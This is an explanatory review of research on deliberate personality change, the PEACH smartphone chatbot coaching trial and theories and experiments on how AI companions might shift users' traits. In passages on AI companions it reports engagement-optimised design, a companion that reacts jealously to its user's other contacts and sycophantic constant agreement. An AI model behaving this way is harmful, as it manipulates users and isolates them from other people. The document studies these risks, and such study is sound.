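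Experiments that randomly assigned people from the same pool of recruits keep most of their strength as evidence, because whatever drew people into them should have affected the treated and untreated groups alike. These include the controlled trials of therapy and Hudson and Fraley's second experiment, in which both halves of the class had the same chance to state their goals and rate themselves.

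Outside trials, efforts at self-improvement do not seem to change personality much. Krämer, Asselmann and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological traits predict who uses self-help products*, followed a representative sample of 2,391 people in Switzerland for two years. A majority had used or bought self-help products such as books and apps at some point, but using them was not associated with personality change. The study was not an experiment, so it could have missed a benefit if people turned to these products when things were getting worse. Still, it suggests that buying a self-improvement app is a poor predictor of whether someone will change.

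### Comparing a programme with a placebo

A waitlist does not prevent demand effects, so trials need a stricter comparison. Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026), in *Volitional Personality Development*, call for active controls, in which the comparison group also does something that could plausibly help. They also want researchers to follow people for longer and to combine self-ratings with informant reports and measures of behaviour. They suggest that programmes adapt to the individual and aim at skills and flexible behaviour as well as at higher or lower trait scores. For example, a shy manager might learn to speak up in meetings without having to become an extravert.

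*Can personality be deliberately changed?* randomly assigned 3,434 adults to an eight-week online training, a placebo programme or a waitlist. Participants in the training chose a character strength to work on, meaning a positive quality such as kindness or perseverance.

The training raised states, with participants showing the chosen strength more than people in either of the other groups. But the placebo changed lasting traits about as much as the training did. Compared with the waitlist group, the training and placebo groups gained similarly in the chosen strength, extraversion and agreeableness, and both became less neurotic. Informants saw no difference among the three groups in how much the strength had changed as a trait.

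Unlike Krämer and colleagues' programmes, this one beat the waitlist, but so did a placebo. This suggests that doing a structured activity for eight weeks, and perhaps expecting it to help, can change how people describe themselves, whatever the activity contains. The result also weakens Roberts's argument that placebo effects could not explain gains among people who were not in distress, since a placebo produced such gains here among adults who had signed up for online training, not therapy.

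So even if users of an AI companion report more change than a waitlist group, the conversations themselves may not be the cause. A new daily routine, or the hope that it will help, might produce the same self-ratings.

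## Trials of coaching delivered by an app or chatbot

In the PEACH trial (short for "personality coach"), 1,523 adults tried to change one of their traits with the help of a chatbot on their phones. It was far larger than the student experiments, and its participants were more like users of AI companions because they exchanged messages with the chatbot every day for about three months. A team led by the University of Zurich published the results in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

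### What the chatbot said and asked

Stieger, Nißen and colleagues (2018), in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, described the programme before they had any results. They recruited German-speaking adults, mostly through university mailings and social media. They excluded people who were in psychotherapy or who scored high on screening questionnaires for depression and other symptoms.

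Participants first filled in Soto and John's questionnaire and saw their own scores. They then chose one of the Big Five traits to raise or lower. The team refused, for ethical reasons, to help anyone become more neurotic, which left nine possible goals. According to figures quoted in *Changing basic personality traits with a smartphone App* (Bownds, 2021), most participants wanted to become less neurotic (26.7%), more conscientious (26.1%) or more extraverted (24.6%). More participants wanted to become less agreeable (6.4%) than more agreeable (4.1%), even though agreeableness is socially desirable.

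The team built the coaching around four "change factors" that it took from research on psychotherapy.

| Change factor | What it means | An exercise from the app |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of a gap | Noticing how you differ from the person you want to be | Write down the pros and cons of changing |
| Use of strengths | Drawing on your abilities and on people who support you | Tell one to three friends or relatives about your goal |
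| Insight | Understanding your own thoughts, feelings and behaviour | Work out which people, places and times of day help or hinder you |
| Practice | Repeating a new behaviour until it becomes a habit | Carry out a small task every day |

The coaching lasted ten weeks, with a week of extra questionnaires before it and another after it. Suppose Nina, a student who wants to be more conscientious, is about to start her third week. On Sunday the chatbot suggests three tasks, and she picks tidying part of her flat every day. She turns it into an if-then plan: "If I have finished dinner, then I clear the kitchen table."

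Each morning, at a time she has chosen, the chatbot sends her a short film or a research finding about personality, for example about the advantages of being conscientious. In the evening it asks how she felt and behaved that day, whether she had a chance to carry out her plan, and whether she did. The third week's theme is triggers, so the chatbot also asks what helped or hindered her. At the end of the week she rates herself on 30 statements about the past seven days.

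Nina can also open a dashboard with a traffic light, which turns green if her daily self-ratings over the past week are more than half a standard deviation closer to her goal than they were in the first week. A green light may encourage her, but she also sees this sign of change shortly before the researchers ask her whether she has changed.

The researchers wrote the chatbot's messages in advance, including 108 tasks (12 for each goal), and a rule-based program selected which ones to send. Users often tapped ready-made answers and typed freely only at certain points, such as when they wrote their if-then plans. If Nina had mentioned a quarrel with her flatmate, the chatbot could not have discussed it unless the researchers had planned for that conversation.

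### How much participants changed

After the coaching, people who wanted to raise a trait rated themselves higher on it by d = 0.52, and people who wanted to lower one rated themselves lower by d = 0.58. Both changes are more than twice the average of 0.219 in Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn's review.

The participants' friends, relatives and partners reported smaller changes. They saw a rise of 0.35 in people who wanted to raise a trait, and a fall of 0.22, which was not statistically significant, in people who wanted to lower one. The University of Zurich's *Smartphone App to Change Your Personality* points out that most people in the second group wanted to become less neurotic, and that others can't easily see whether someone worries less. Both self-ratings and observers' ratings still showed the changes three months after the coaching ended.

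However, the waitlist group waited only four weeks before getting the same coaching, so the randomised comparison with untreated people covers just the first month. In that month, the coached group changed more than the waitlist group. The figures of 0.52 and 0.58 compare people with themselves three months earlier, and so do the follow-up results. According to the University of Zurich, by the end of the trial the waitlist group had taken part for two months and the other group for more than three, so any comparison of the groups after the first month is between people who had less coaching and people who had more.

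The first month's results still rule out some explanations. Participants chose a goal just after seeing their scores, so regression to the mean could have made some of them seem to improve. That effect should appear at the next measurement, however soon, but the waiting group did not move towards its goals. The waiting group also answered the same weekly questionnaires as the coached group, so having a goal and answering questions about oneself did not seem to be enough to produce change within a month.

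Four weeks is too short to rule out slower influences. In Krämer and colleagues' trial, people who waited three months did improve. PEACH participants who were waiting may also have put off changing because they knew their coaching would start soon. PEACH also had no placebo programme, and the placebo in *Can personality be deliberately changed?* raised self-ratings about as much as the real training did.

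The observers' ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because many observers probably knew which change to look for. In the first week, the app asked participants to tell friends or relatives about their goal and keep them informed. The researchers also asked participants to recruit their observers from among their friends, relatives and partners.

### Who stayed to the end

Only 552 of the 1,523 participants (36.2%) filled in the questionnaire at the end of the coaching, even though the team offered lottery tickets for taking part and messaged people who had not used the app for three days. Of the participants, 437 answered three months later and 157 after a year. According to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, those who finished were slightly more conscientious at the start than those who dropped out, by 0.15 in their own ratings and 0.29 in their observers'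 ratings.

People who weren't changing may have been more likely to quit. If those who finished gained 0.52 and everyone else stayed the same, the average gain for everyone who started would be about 0.19. The assumption is pessimistic, since some people who quit had probably changed a little, but 0.19 is a better guide than 0.52 to what would happen if a health service offered the app to everyone who wanted it.

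Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) report in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* that after a year, the gains in extraversion and conscientiousness had lasted and neuroticism had fallen further. But only about a tenth of those who started answered after a year, and they were more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic than the rest.

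### Whole traits or parts of them

Soto and John's questionnaire divides each trait into three narrower facets, each measured by four statements. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* reports how the facets changed in people with the three most popular goals. The figures below are changes in self-ratings since the start, in standard deviations. The statistical model used removes measurement error, so they are probably somewhat higher than raw scores would give.

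| Goal | Facet | End of coaching | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less neuroticism (168 people) | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| | Emotional volatility | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| More conscientiousness (140 people) | Productiveness | +0.64 | +0.93 |
| | Organization | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| | Responsibility | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| More extraversion (110 people) | Sociability | +0.89 | +1.00 |
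| | Assertiveness | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.15 (not significant) |
| | Energy level | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |

People who wanted to be more extraverted came to see themselves as much more sociable but hardly more assertive or energetic. An average score for extraversion would have shown only a moderate rise in the whole trait. The participants may have worked on what they cared about most. Most people in this group were single men, who perhaps wanted to meet a partner more than they wanted to become more assertive.

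Some facets changed on only one or two of the four statements that measure them. Scores on the depression facet fell because people reported feeling more comfortable with themselves and more optimistic after setbacks, while their answers about feeling sad or depressed did not change significantly. People in the extraversion group agreed more that they had "an assertive personality" but answered the other three statements about assertiveness much as before. They may have had in mind a kind of assertiveness that those statements don't cover. But their answers would also follow this pattern if their self-concept had changed more than their behaviour.

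The observers did not confirm this pattern. They saw no significant rise in sociability, the facet on which participants reported the largest change, and no significant change in any facet of neuroticism or conscientiousness. They did report that people in the extraversion group had become more assertive by the three-month follow-up (0.40), which the participants had barely noticed.

Small samples explain some of this disagreement. In the extraversion group, observers rated only 76 participants at the end of the coaching and 54 three months later, so the analysis could easily have missed modest changes. The main analysis was more likely to detect an effect because it combined people with different goals. Some observers may also have kept an outdated view of participants, or not seen them in the settings where they had changed.

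### Which weeks went with change

Allemand and colleagues used the weekly questionnaires to study how the change came about. They analysed 679 participants whose goals were among the three most popular. These participants were 25 years old on average, and more than half were students. Every week, they rated their states over the past seven days, using statements such as "I was rather quiet". They also answered nine questions about whether they had drawn on their strengths, gained insight and practised new behaviour. The questions did not cover the first change factor, awareness of a gap.

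People's personality states moved steadily towards their goals. Over eleven weeks, emotional stability rose by 0.54 points on the 1-to-5 scale, conscientiousness by 0.42 and extraversion by 0.30. About one in ten people in the conscientiousness and extraversion groups moved away from their goal, as did about one in thirty in the emotional stability group.

The analysis then compared each person's weeks with one another. In weeks when participants reported more of the change factors (strengths, insight and practice) than usual, their states were also closer to their goals (a correlation of .22). This could be because someone in a good mood on Sunday answers every question favourably. The results from one week to the next are more informative. When someone scored one standard deviation higher than usual on the change factors, their states the following week tended to be 0.07 standard deviations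 closer to the goal. States closer to the goal did not predict higher change factors the following week.

The link to the following week was significant for extraversion and emotional stability but not for conscientiousness. It is also small and rests entirely on self-reports. Allemand and colleagues warn that participants' expectations or wishful thinking may have affected their answers.

The analysis can't show which part of the coaching worked. People who reported more insight in a given week nearly always also reported more practice and more use of strengths, with correlations of about .90. The app worked on all of these at once, so they may really have risen together. But participants may also have based all their answers on whether they felt the coaching was going well.

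The app's benefits also differed from person to person. *Interindividual Differences in Treatment Effects of a Personality Change Intervention* used data from 873 participants to estimate how the coaching affected satisfaction with life, compared with waiting. The coaching raised one of two measures of satisfaction by 0.21 on average. The estimated effect was positive for about 30% of participants, absent for 65% and negative for 5%. These individual estimates depend on a statistical model, because nobody can both receive coaching and go without it. Even so, an app that helps on average may harm some users.

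### Coaching by text message and by phone

Before PEACH, some of the same researchers tested two weeks of coaching by text message in two studies with 255 people in total. According to Allemand and colleagues, participants chose to work on either self-discipline or openness to new activities, and each group gained more than the other on the facet it had chosen. Both groups received coaching and presumably hoped it would work, so general enthusiasm can't explain the difference. However, participants knew which facet they were supposed to improve, and they had chosen their own group.

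A later trial by Jaworski, Balconi and colleagues (2025), *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, targeted only that trait. It enrolled 38 people with multiple sclerosis and 22 healthy adults aged 60 or over, because low conscientiousness is associated with poorer health and faster cognitive decline in such groups. The researchers randomly assigned participants to twelve weeks of coaching or an equally long waitlist, so the trial, unlike PEACH, had an untreated group for the whole programme.

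Participants in the coached group chose the values that mattered most to them and set specific goals for each. Someone who wanted to be "more spiritual" might plan to meditate for five minutes every weekday evening. The app sent reminders and recorded how many times in a row they had met each goal. The coaching conversations were with a human coach, first in person and then remotely, and totaled about six and a half hours.

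Of the 44 people who remained at the end, 20 had received the coaching. The coached group's conscientiousness rose from 40.2 to 44.5, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 in the general population, while the waiting group's fell from 43.5 to 42.4. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.015). On Soto and John's questionnaire, which the participants also completed, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

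Jaworski and colleagues report the coached group's gain as d = 0.93, but they seem to have divided the gain by the standard deviation of people's changes in score rather than of the scores themselves. Dividing by the standard deviation of scores in the general population gives 0.43, which is close to the PEACH results.

The trial was small, relied on self-ratings of personality and did not follow people after the twelve weeks. It also can't separate the effect of the app from that of the coach, who may have caused most of the change. Jaworski and colleagues plan to test whether AI can replace the coach.

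### From a coach to a companion

PEACH participants chose a trait to change, and the chatbot reminded them of that goal twice a day. The goal and the reminders probably helped them to change, but also gave them a reason to report change that had not happened. People who use a companion app for company usually have no such goal. If they began to rate themselves differently, demand effects would be a less likely explanation, although their self-concept could still have changed without the trait changing.

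PEACH participants also did much of the work away from the chatbot, by tidying a room or going to the gym. The chatbot mostly set these tasks and checked on them. A companion that only chats may never get its user to practise anything, and in Hudson, Briley and colleagues' study it was completing challenges that predicted change. So the PEACH results are a poor guide to how much a companion would change someone who just enjoys talking to it.

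In other respects a companion might have more influence than PEACH did. It can respond to whatever its user brings up, and the user may become attached to it. In psychotherapy, the quality of the working relationship between therapist and patient correlates at .28 with treatment success, and Stieger and colleagues expected something similar with a chatbot. They made two versions, one that called itself "I" ("May I help you?") and one that never did ("Do you need help?"), and predicted that people would form a closer relationship with the first and change more. The analysis of weekly change did not include users' relationship with the chatbot, though Allemand and colleagues suggest that future studies of chatbot coaching should consider it.

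The coaching in PEACH may also have changed people in a way they had not asked for. Participants who had chosen to work on conscientiousness, extraversion or another trait came to feel more comfortable with themselves, which the questionnaire measures as part of neuroticism. Most of them would probably have welcomed this, but without an untreated group over the same three months, it is impossible to say whether the coaching caused it.

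## Theories of how an AI companion could change a user's traits

AI companions don't give most users the goals and tasks that a coach would, so these users could change only through repeated ordinary conversation. Psychologists have theories about how repeated experiences shape traits, which they developed to explain the effects of things like jobs and friendships. Several writers have since suggested how AI could have similar effects.

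### From one evening to a lasting trait

One widely used theory is the TESSERA framework, which Wrzus and Roberts set out in *Processes of Personality Development in Adulthood* (2017). It divides daily life into short sequences of four steps, which give the framework its name. Suppose Tom, a reserved man who has just moved to a new city, talks to a chatty AI companion every evening because he wants company, with no wish to change.

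| Step | What it means | One of Tom's evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering situation | Something that calls for a response | At nine o'clock the app asks how his day went |
| Expectancy | What he thinks will happen | He expects interest and no criticism |
| State and its expression | What he feels, thinks and does | He tells a long, funny story about his boss, which he would never do at work |
| Reaction | How he and others respond | The companion replies enthusiastically, and he feels good |

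One such evening doesn't change a trait, but according to Wrzus and Roberts, many repetitions can produce lasting change through reflective and associative processes. In reflection, Tom thinks about his evenings and perhaps concludes that he is better company than he had assumed. In association, talking and feeling good go together so often that talking starts to come more easily, even if he draws no conclusion.

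States help to keep a trait where it is when they match the person's usual level, and push it towards change when they don't. Tom's talkative evenings could therefore make him more extraverted, but the same evenings would change an already talkative user very little.

Researchers have tested parts of this theory by following people in daily life, for example in *Daily life processes predict long-term development in explicit and implicit representations* (2021). According to the summary in a more recent paper led by Küchler, *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood*, frequent social situations and sociable behaviour went with later rises in extraversion, and empathic behaviour predicted rises in agreeableness. As with the weekly challenges in Hudson, Briley and colleagues' study, the change in personality may have come before the behaviour. In the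 eight-week course that Küchler and colleagues studied, states were linked to general self-ratings only for emotional stability.

Küchler also reports an experiment in which researchers got 231 people aged 18 to 93 to change their behaviour and then compare themselves either with how they used to be or with other people. Whichever comparison they made, participants' descriptions of their own emotional stability and extraversion changed, but their implicit self-concepts did not. If Tom's companion remarks that he sounds more relaxed than last month, it prompts him to compare himself with how he used to be. His questionnaire answers may then change well before anything else about him does.

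It is also unclear which states have to change. *The ABCs of Personality Trait Change* divides states into feelings, behaviour and thoughts, and lists four possibilities:

- Each trait depends on particular components, such as behaviour.
- All the components have to shift together.
- A change in any one of them is enough.
- The answer differs from person to person.

Tom's evenings with his AI companion change how he feels and perhaps what he thinks of himself, but not how he behaves towards his colleagues. His good moods might eventually make him more extraverted if changing any one component of a trait is enough to change the trait, but they will not if extraversion depends on how he behaves with people.

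### What has to be in place for change

Jackson and Wright's review identifies four mechanisms that theories of personality change have in common: preconditions, triggers, reinforcers and integrators. Roughly, preconditions make change possible, triggers start new behaviour, reinforcers keep it going, and integrators make it part of who the person is. In Tom's case, a precondition might be that nobody in the new city expects him to be quiet. The nightly message is a trigger, and the companion's enthusiasm is a reinforcer. Integration would happen if he came to think of himself as talkative and acted that way elsewhere.

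A companion provides triggers and reinforcers every day, which few friends could do. *My new home*, a plan for a study of people moving into nursing homes, argues that personality changes because of the shifts in routine and social contact that follow an event, not because of the event alone. By that argument, downloading an app shouldn't change a user's personality by itself, but an hour of conversation every evening might.

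Integration is harder, because Tom can be talkative with the companion for years and stay quiet everywhere else. Jackson and Wright call the evidence for all four mechanisms "mixed and inconclusive". They think change is most likely to be gradual, but can be abrupt when people deliberately attempt it or when biological mechanisms are involved. Neither applies to Tom, so on their account he should change slowly if at all.

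These theories don't specify which traits an AI would change, or in which direction. Mayer (2025) addresses that question in *How Human Personality Will Change With the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reasoning from the effects of earlier technologies, how people interact with AI, and what happens to mental skills that people stop using. He expects AI to affect many parts of personality, from motives to self-concept. He suggests that psychologists classify the ways people use AI and relate each to measures of personality. Someone who uses AI as a coach may change differently from someone who uses it for company or for work.

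### Imitating the companion's manner

People often copy the expressions and behaviour of those they talk to without noticing. A user who does this with a chatty companion every evening might become chattier in general. Experiments have found that people's ratings of their own traits can move towards the AI's during a single conversation.

A 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society* by Selcen Ozturkcan, Inci Toral-Manson and colleagues describes a less obvious form of imitation. Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026) explains the argument in some detail. The researchers think people who repeatedly interact with sociable machines gradually adapt to what the machines can handle. They become clearer, more consistent and more predictable, a condition the paper calls "robotoid humanness". Other people give us mixed feedback that we can dispute, whereas "algorithmic feedback is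 engineered to converge", so it steers users towards a narrower version of themselves.

The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* says the research "has found" this effect. But the underlying paper is entirely theoretical and tested nobody, as *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn* (Nield, 2026) points out. Toral-Manson told Nautilus that early signs include people changing how they speak to voice assistants and writing job applications for screening software. These are weak evidence of a change in personality, because people also adjust their speech temporarily to suit a listener, as they do with toddlers.

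Toral-Manson expects a chatbot to have little effect on the personality of someone who asks it 20 questions a day about train times, and more on that of someone who tells it every night how their day went. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, similarly argue that the habits people form with chatbots carry over to how they treat each other.

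If imitation works, a chatty companion should raise extraversion and a reserved one should lower it. Becoming more predictable would presumably mean lower openness. The *AI & Society* paper proposes experiments that track how people express themselves over repeated conversations, and predicts the strongest effects from the most humanlike machines. If researchers randomly assigned people to chatty or reserved companions and both groups ended up equally extraverted with other people, that would be strong evidence against the imitation theory. Friends in the Dutch study of adolescents and young adults did not grow more alike over time, which is a reason to expect that result.

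### Rewards for opening up and constant agreement

People tend to disclose more to a computer than to a person, partly because they are less afraid of being judged, according to research cited in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*. A user might tell a companion that he is afraid of losing his job, get a kind reply and tell it more the next day. Companies also have a commercial reason to reward this disclosure. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that the developers of the companion chatbot XiaoIce explicitly optimised it for user engagement.

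If opening up to the companion keeps going well, Tom may come to worry less about what others think of him, and his neuroticism should fall. This theory would be less likely if he became steadily more open with the companion but stayed just as anxious and guarded with his sister.

The reward may also be weaker than it looks, because Tom knows that his companion is an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026) found that the AI had an advantage over human partners only when participants thought they were talking to a human.

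Constant agreement could instead make users less agreeable. The philosopher Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that companions don't respond to cruel or aggressive behaviour with the anger or rejection a person would show, so users may conclude that the behaviour is acceptable. Companions also require no empathy, and a user who gets used to this may make less effort with people. Experiments on sycophancy have begun to measure the short-term effects.

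Leuenberger suggests giving companions adjustable levels of agreeableness, which would also give researchers a good way to test whether constant agreement affects how considerate users are. They could randomly assign some users to a companion that pushes back and others to one that nearly always agrees. If flatmates and partners rated both groups as equally considerate a year later, constant agreement probably has little effect on this trait.

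Constant agreement may not change people in any particular direction. A reward shapes behaviour when it follows some actions and not others. A companion that responds with the same delight whether a user is witty or sulky gives them no reason to prefer one to the other, so it may encourage whatever they already do.

### Less practice with other people

Mayer suggests that people who rely on AI for companionship may have fewer experiences with others. Someone who spends their evenings with the app has fewer chances to introduce themselves to a neighbour or make up after an argument. *Beyond Overlap* describes the possible result as a comfort zone. Real relationships are uncertain but give people practice in handling difficult situations, and a companion's reliable warmth may leave them less able to cope with conflict. The companion could also discourage other contact directly, as in Knox and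 colleagues' example of one that reacts jealously when its user sees other people.

This theory predicts lower extraversion, especially sociability. It is wrong if companion users see other people as much as before, which surveys can partly check, or if those who do see people less become no less sociable than those whose social lives stay the same. Some users may even gain social practice, for example by rehearsing a difficult conversation with the AI before having it with a person. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* says AI may help people build social skills if they use it as a tool, or replace relationships if they find its benefits too hard to get from others.

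Imitating a chatty AI companion would tend to make a user more extraverted, while losing practice at socializing with people would tend to make them less so. A study that found no change in extraversion might have missed two effects that cancelled out. Measuring how much time users spend with other people, as well as their personality, would help separate the two effects.

### Letting the AI do the planning

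People may also lose skills they hand over to AI. Mayer says in an interview with UNH, *What Should Users Make of New Google AI Tool?* (2026), that this could happen with reading, writing, personal planning or anything else they delegate. Suppose Tom's companion reminds him of every bill and plans his week. He might get worse at planning, and if he also stopped caring about it, his conscientiousness would fall.

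But a skill is different from a trait. Someone who has forgotten how to read a map isn't less conscientious, and neither is someone who organises a trip with AI and arrives on time. Tom may even look more conscientious while he is getting reminders. The fairest test would be a few weeks without them. If he still pays his bills and keeps his appointments, the disuse theory is wrong about his conscientiousness, even if he has become slower at drawing up a budget.

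The theory could also apply to openness, because people who let AI choose for them may explore less. Mayer's own example shows how AI could instead encourage exploration. A Google executive asked the company's AI for family holiday ideas and found its suggestion of travelling by train novel and appealing. Mayer also asked an AI about holidays, then put the same question to someone at the gym, enjoyed the conversation and got more useful advice. Using AI doesn't have to replace exploration or human contact, so any prediction about a trait depends on what people do with the suggestions and the time they save.

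### Being told who you are

People learn what they are like partly from others. If people laugh at your jokes, you may come to think of yourself as funny. In *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), Leuenberger argues that the reactions and advice of AI companions can shape a person's identity in the same way. A companion may tell a user that he is thoughtful, or that he handled an argument with his boss calmly, and he may start to describe himself in those words.

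Leuenberger thinks that talking about oneself to a companion can encourage reflection, much as a diary does, and that users can safely try out sides of themselves that they would be embarrassed to show others. For example, a user could play a confident version of themselves and find that they like it. But the companion has only the user's account of events and can't check it with anyone else. If a user wrongly blames others for every quarrel, the companion's agreement may strengthen that belief. Mayer worries that the boundary between a person's own preferences and the AI's could blur, and recommends that people who use AI more also work on understanding themselves.

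Since companions tend to be encouraging, this theory predicts that users will rate themselves as more emotionally stable. To test it, companions could repeatedly tell one randomly chosen group of users that they are calm and another that they are curious. If the two groups' self-descriptions didn't change, that would count against the theory. Even if only the self-descriptions changed at first, the trait could follow later. If Tom believes he is good company, he may accept an invitation he would once have declined, and find that he enjoys himself.

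### Why traits might hardly move

All five theories must account for whatever normally keeps personality stable. Donnellan (2019), in *Personality Stability*, describes how people select, interpret and influence their surroundings in ways that fit their traits. Tom may pick a quiet companion instead of a chatty one. If he gets a chatty one, he may find it tiring, or answer so briefly that its replies become short too. His job, flat and old friends also stay the same while he uses the app.

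Choices that people make because of their traits can strengthen those traits over time. *When traits meet the moment* gives the example of a socially anxious person who goes to a gathering expecting rejection, feels tense and withdraws. After many such occasions, avoidance becomes part of the person's character. An AI companion would make it easier for the person to stay at home, and so could leave them more withdrawn.

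AI may also reinforce existing traits by adapting to its user. *Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025) simulated long conversations between chatbots and users with different personalities, and measured the chatbots' apparent traits before and after. The user's personality readily shifted the chatbot's agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, but had less effect on its emotional stability and intellect (close to openness). If a companion becomes more reserved because its user is reserved, the user has little outgoing behavior to imitate. By the same reasoning, imitation is more likely to change a user's emotional stability, because the AI is more likely to keep its own manner in that trait. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how real people would respond.

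Knox and colleagues cite the concern that a companion's ability to adjust to someone's personality and tastes may give it more influence over what they do, rather than less. A companion that sounds like Tom might be better at persuading him to join a club than one that irritates him. How it would use that influence depends on what its developers designed it to do, and a companion built to keep him talking would probably not encourage him to go out.

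### How small daily shifts would add up

Even if one of these theories is right, a single conversation probably has only a tiny effect. Whether many tiny effects could add up to a noticeable change depends on how quickly each one fades. The toy model below illustrates this with invented numbers. *It's About Time* (Wilt and Revelle, 2022) discusses more serious computational models of how people change and stay the same.

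Suppose each day's talk with the companion raises a user's extraversion by a small amount, s, and a fraction r of the accumulated rise remains the next day. The total rise grows until each day's gain equals the loss since the day before. At that point, total = r × total + s, so the total settles at s/(1 − r).

Let s be 0.01 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of changing one answer on Soto and John's twelve extraversion statements. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a shift to fade.

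| Half-life | r | Total after 30 days | Where the total settles | Three months after he then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.500 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 7 days | 0.906 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 30 days | 0.977 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 90 days | 0.992 | 0.27 | 1.30 | 0.65 |

Every row assumes the same conversations, so the results differ only because of how long the conversations' effects last. If the effects have a half-life of one day, years of daily use would raise Tom's extraversion by only 0.02, which is too small to detect. With a half-life of 30 days, it would rise by about 0.44, more than the average change after a first job.

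A month-long study could easily miss the effect of half-life, because half-lives of 30 and 90 days give similar totals after 30 days (0.22 and 0.27) but very different ones in the long run. The long-run total of 1.30 for a 90-day half-life also casts doubt on the model, since nothing in the research on life events suggests that everyday experience changes people that much. Either shifts don't last that long or the daily gain shrinks as they build up.

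Imitation should slow down as Tom becomes more like the companion. Suppose the companion starts out one standard deviation more extraverted than he is, and each day's talk closes 1% of the remaining gap. The first day's shift is again 0.01 standard deviations, but if shifts fade with a half-life of 30 days, the total settles at about 0.30 instead of 0.44.

The model also shows the difference between an effect that the app keeps renewing and one that lasts without it. A course ends after a few weeks, but Knox and colleagues observe that a relationship with a companion has no natural endpoint, so Tom could stay at 0.44 as long as he kept talking to it. Three months after he stopped, he would be only 0.05 above where he began. For the change to last longer, something besides the companion would have to sustain it. If he had become a little more talkative at work, his colleagues might have started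 asking him to lunch, and those lunches would continue after he deleted the app.

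## Experiments with a single AI conversation

In the toy model, each conversation shifts a user slightly. Researchers can test this by having people rate themselves just before and just after one conversation, so that little else could have changed them in between. But these experiments can only detect a change in someone's state or self-concept, not in a trait.

### Two people talking for ten minutes

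The main AI experiment builds on one with human pairs. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations*, Welker, Wheatley and colleagues (2024) put 96 people into groups of four and had each person talk to the other three in turn, for about ten minutes each. Participants rated themselves on 60 traits before and after talking. Two people's self-ratings tended to be more alike after their conversation, and pairs that converged more also enjoyed their conversation more.

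However, self-ratings can also converge when nobody talks. Izuma and Kakinuma (2025), in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*, had people rate themselves on the same 60 traits several times, do arithmetic in between, and not communicate with anyone. Their ratings still became more alike, because people answer less haphazardly when they see the same questions again. Suppose Maya and Leo both think of themselves as fairly cheerful, about 70 out of 100. The first time, she happens to answer 80 and he answers 60, and the second time they answer 73 and 68. Neither has changed their mind, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5.

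Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, tested this explanation on 64 new people, who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, without a conversation in between. Their ratings also converged, but less than those of people who had talked. The difference was d = 0.28 after one conversation and 0.54 across all conversations. The team recruited the new group later instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, talking seems to increase convergence beyond the effect of answering twice.

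Some of the added similarity may not come from the partner. After one conversation, participants' self-ratings had also moved towards the typical person's, while the comparison group showed no significant shift of this kind. If Maya and Leo both start describing themselves in more typical terms, they will look more alike even if neither has picked up any of the other's personality.

### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

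In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced one of the two people in the conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They had 92 US adults rate themselves on 20 traits, using sliders from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). Twelve traits were flattering, such as "cheerful" and "loyal", and eight were unflattering, such as "selfish" and "whiny". Participants then chatted with the AI by text for 5 to 15 minutes (nine on average) and rated themselves again on the same sliders.

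The researchers randomly gave half the participants a list of personal topics, such as what they valued most in a friendship. The other half got impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

To measure the AI's personality, the team had GPT-4o rate itself on the same 20 traits 100 times and averaged the answers. It scored 87 for "trustworthy", 80 for "enthusiastic" and 9 for "jealous". These self-ratings mostly matched how the AI came across in conversation, which an AI's questionnaire answers need not do. Participants' average ratings of the AI correlated at .95 with its own.

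Li and colleagues then calculated how far each participant was from the AI. They converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1, took the gap between the participant's rating (x) and the AI's (y) on each trait, and added up the 20 gaps:

D = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₂₀ − y₂₀|

If a participant rates herself 0.60 for "cheerful" and the AI's score is 0.79, that trait adds 0.19 to her distance from the AI. The total could range from 0, if she matched the AI on every trait, to 20.

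| Topics | Distance before | Distance after | Fall | Fall per slider, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.188 | 3.832 | 0.356 | 1.8 |
| Impersonal | 4.545 | 4.384 | 0.161 | 0.8 |

The last column shows the fall divided by 20, the number of traits. In the personal-topic group, the average gap between a participant and the AI shrank from about 21 points to 19. This group moved significantly more than the other group (p = 0.026), whose movement was not statistically significant.

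A shift of 1.8 points is small (d = 0.07), since participants' ratings on a typical slider had a standard deviation of about 24 points. It probably also overstates how far personality ratings in general would move, because the team deliberately chose traits that earlier research had found likely to change in a short interaction. The sliders also cover the Big Five unevenly, as only "organized" is clearly about conscientiousness and none is clearly about openness.

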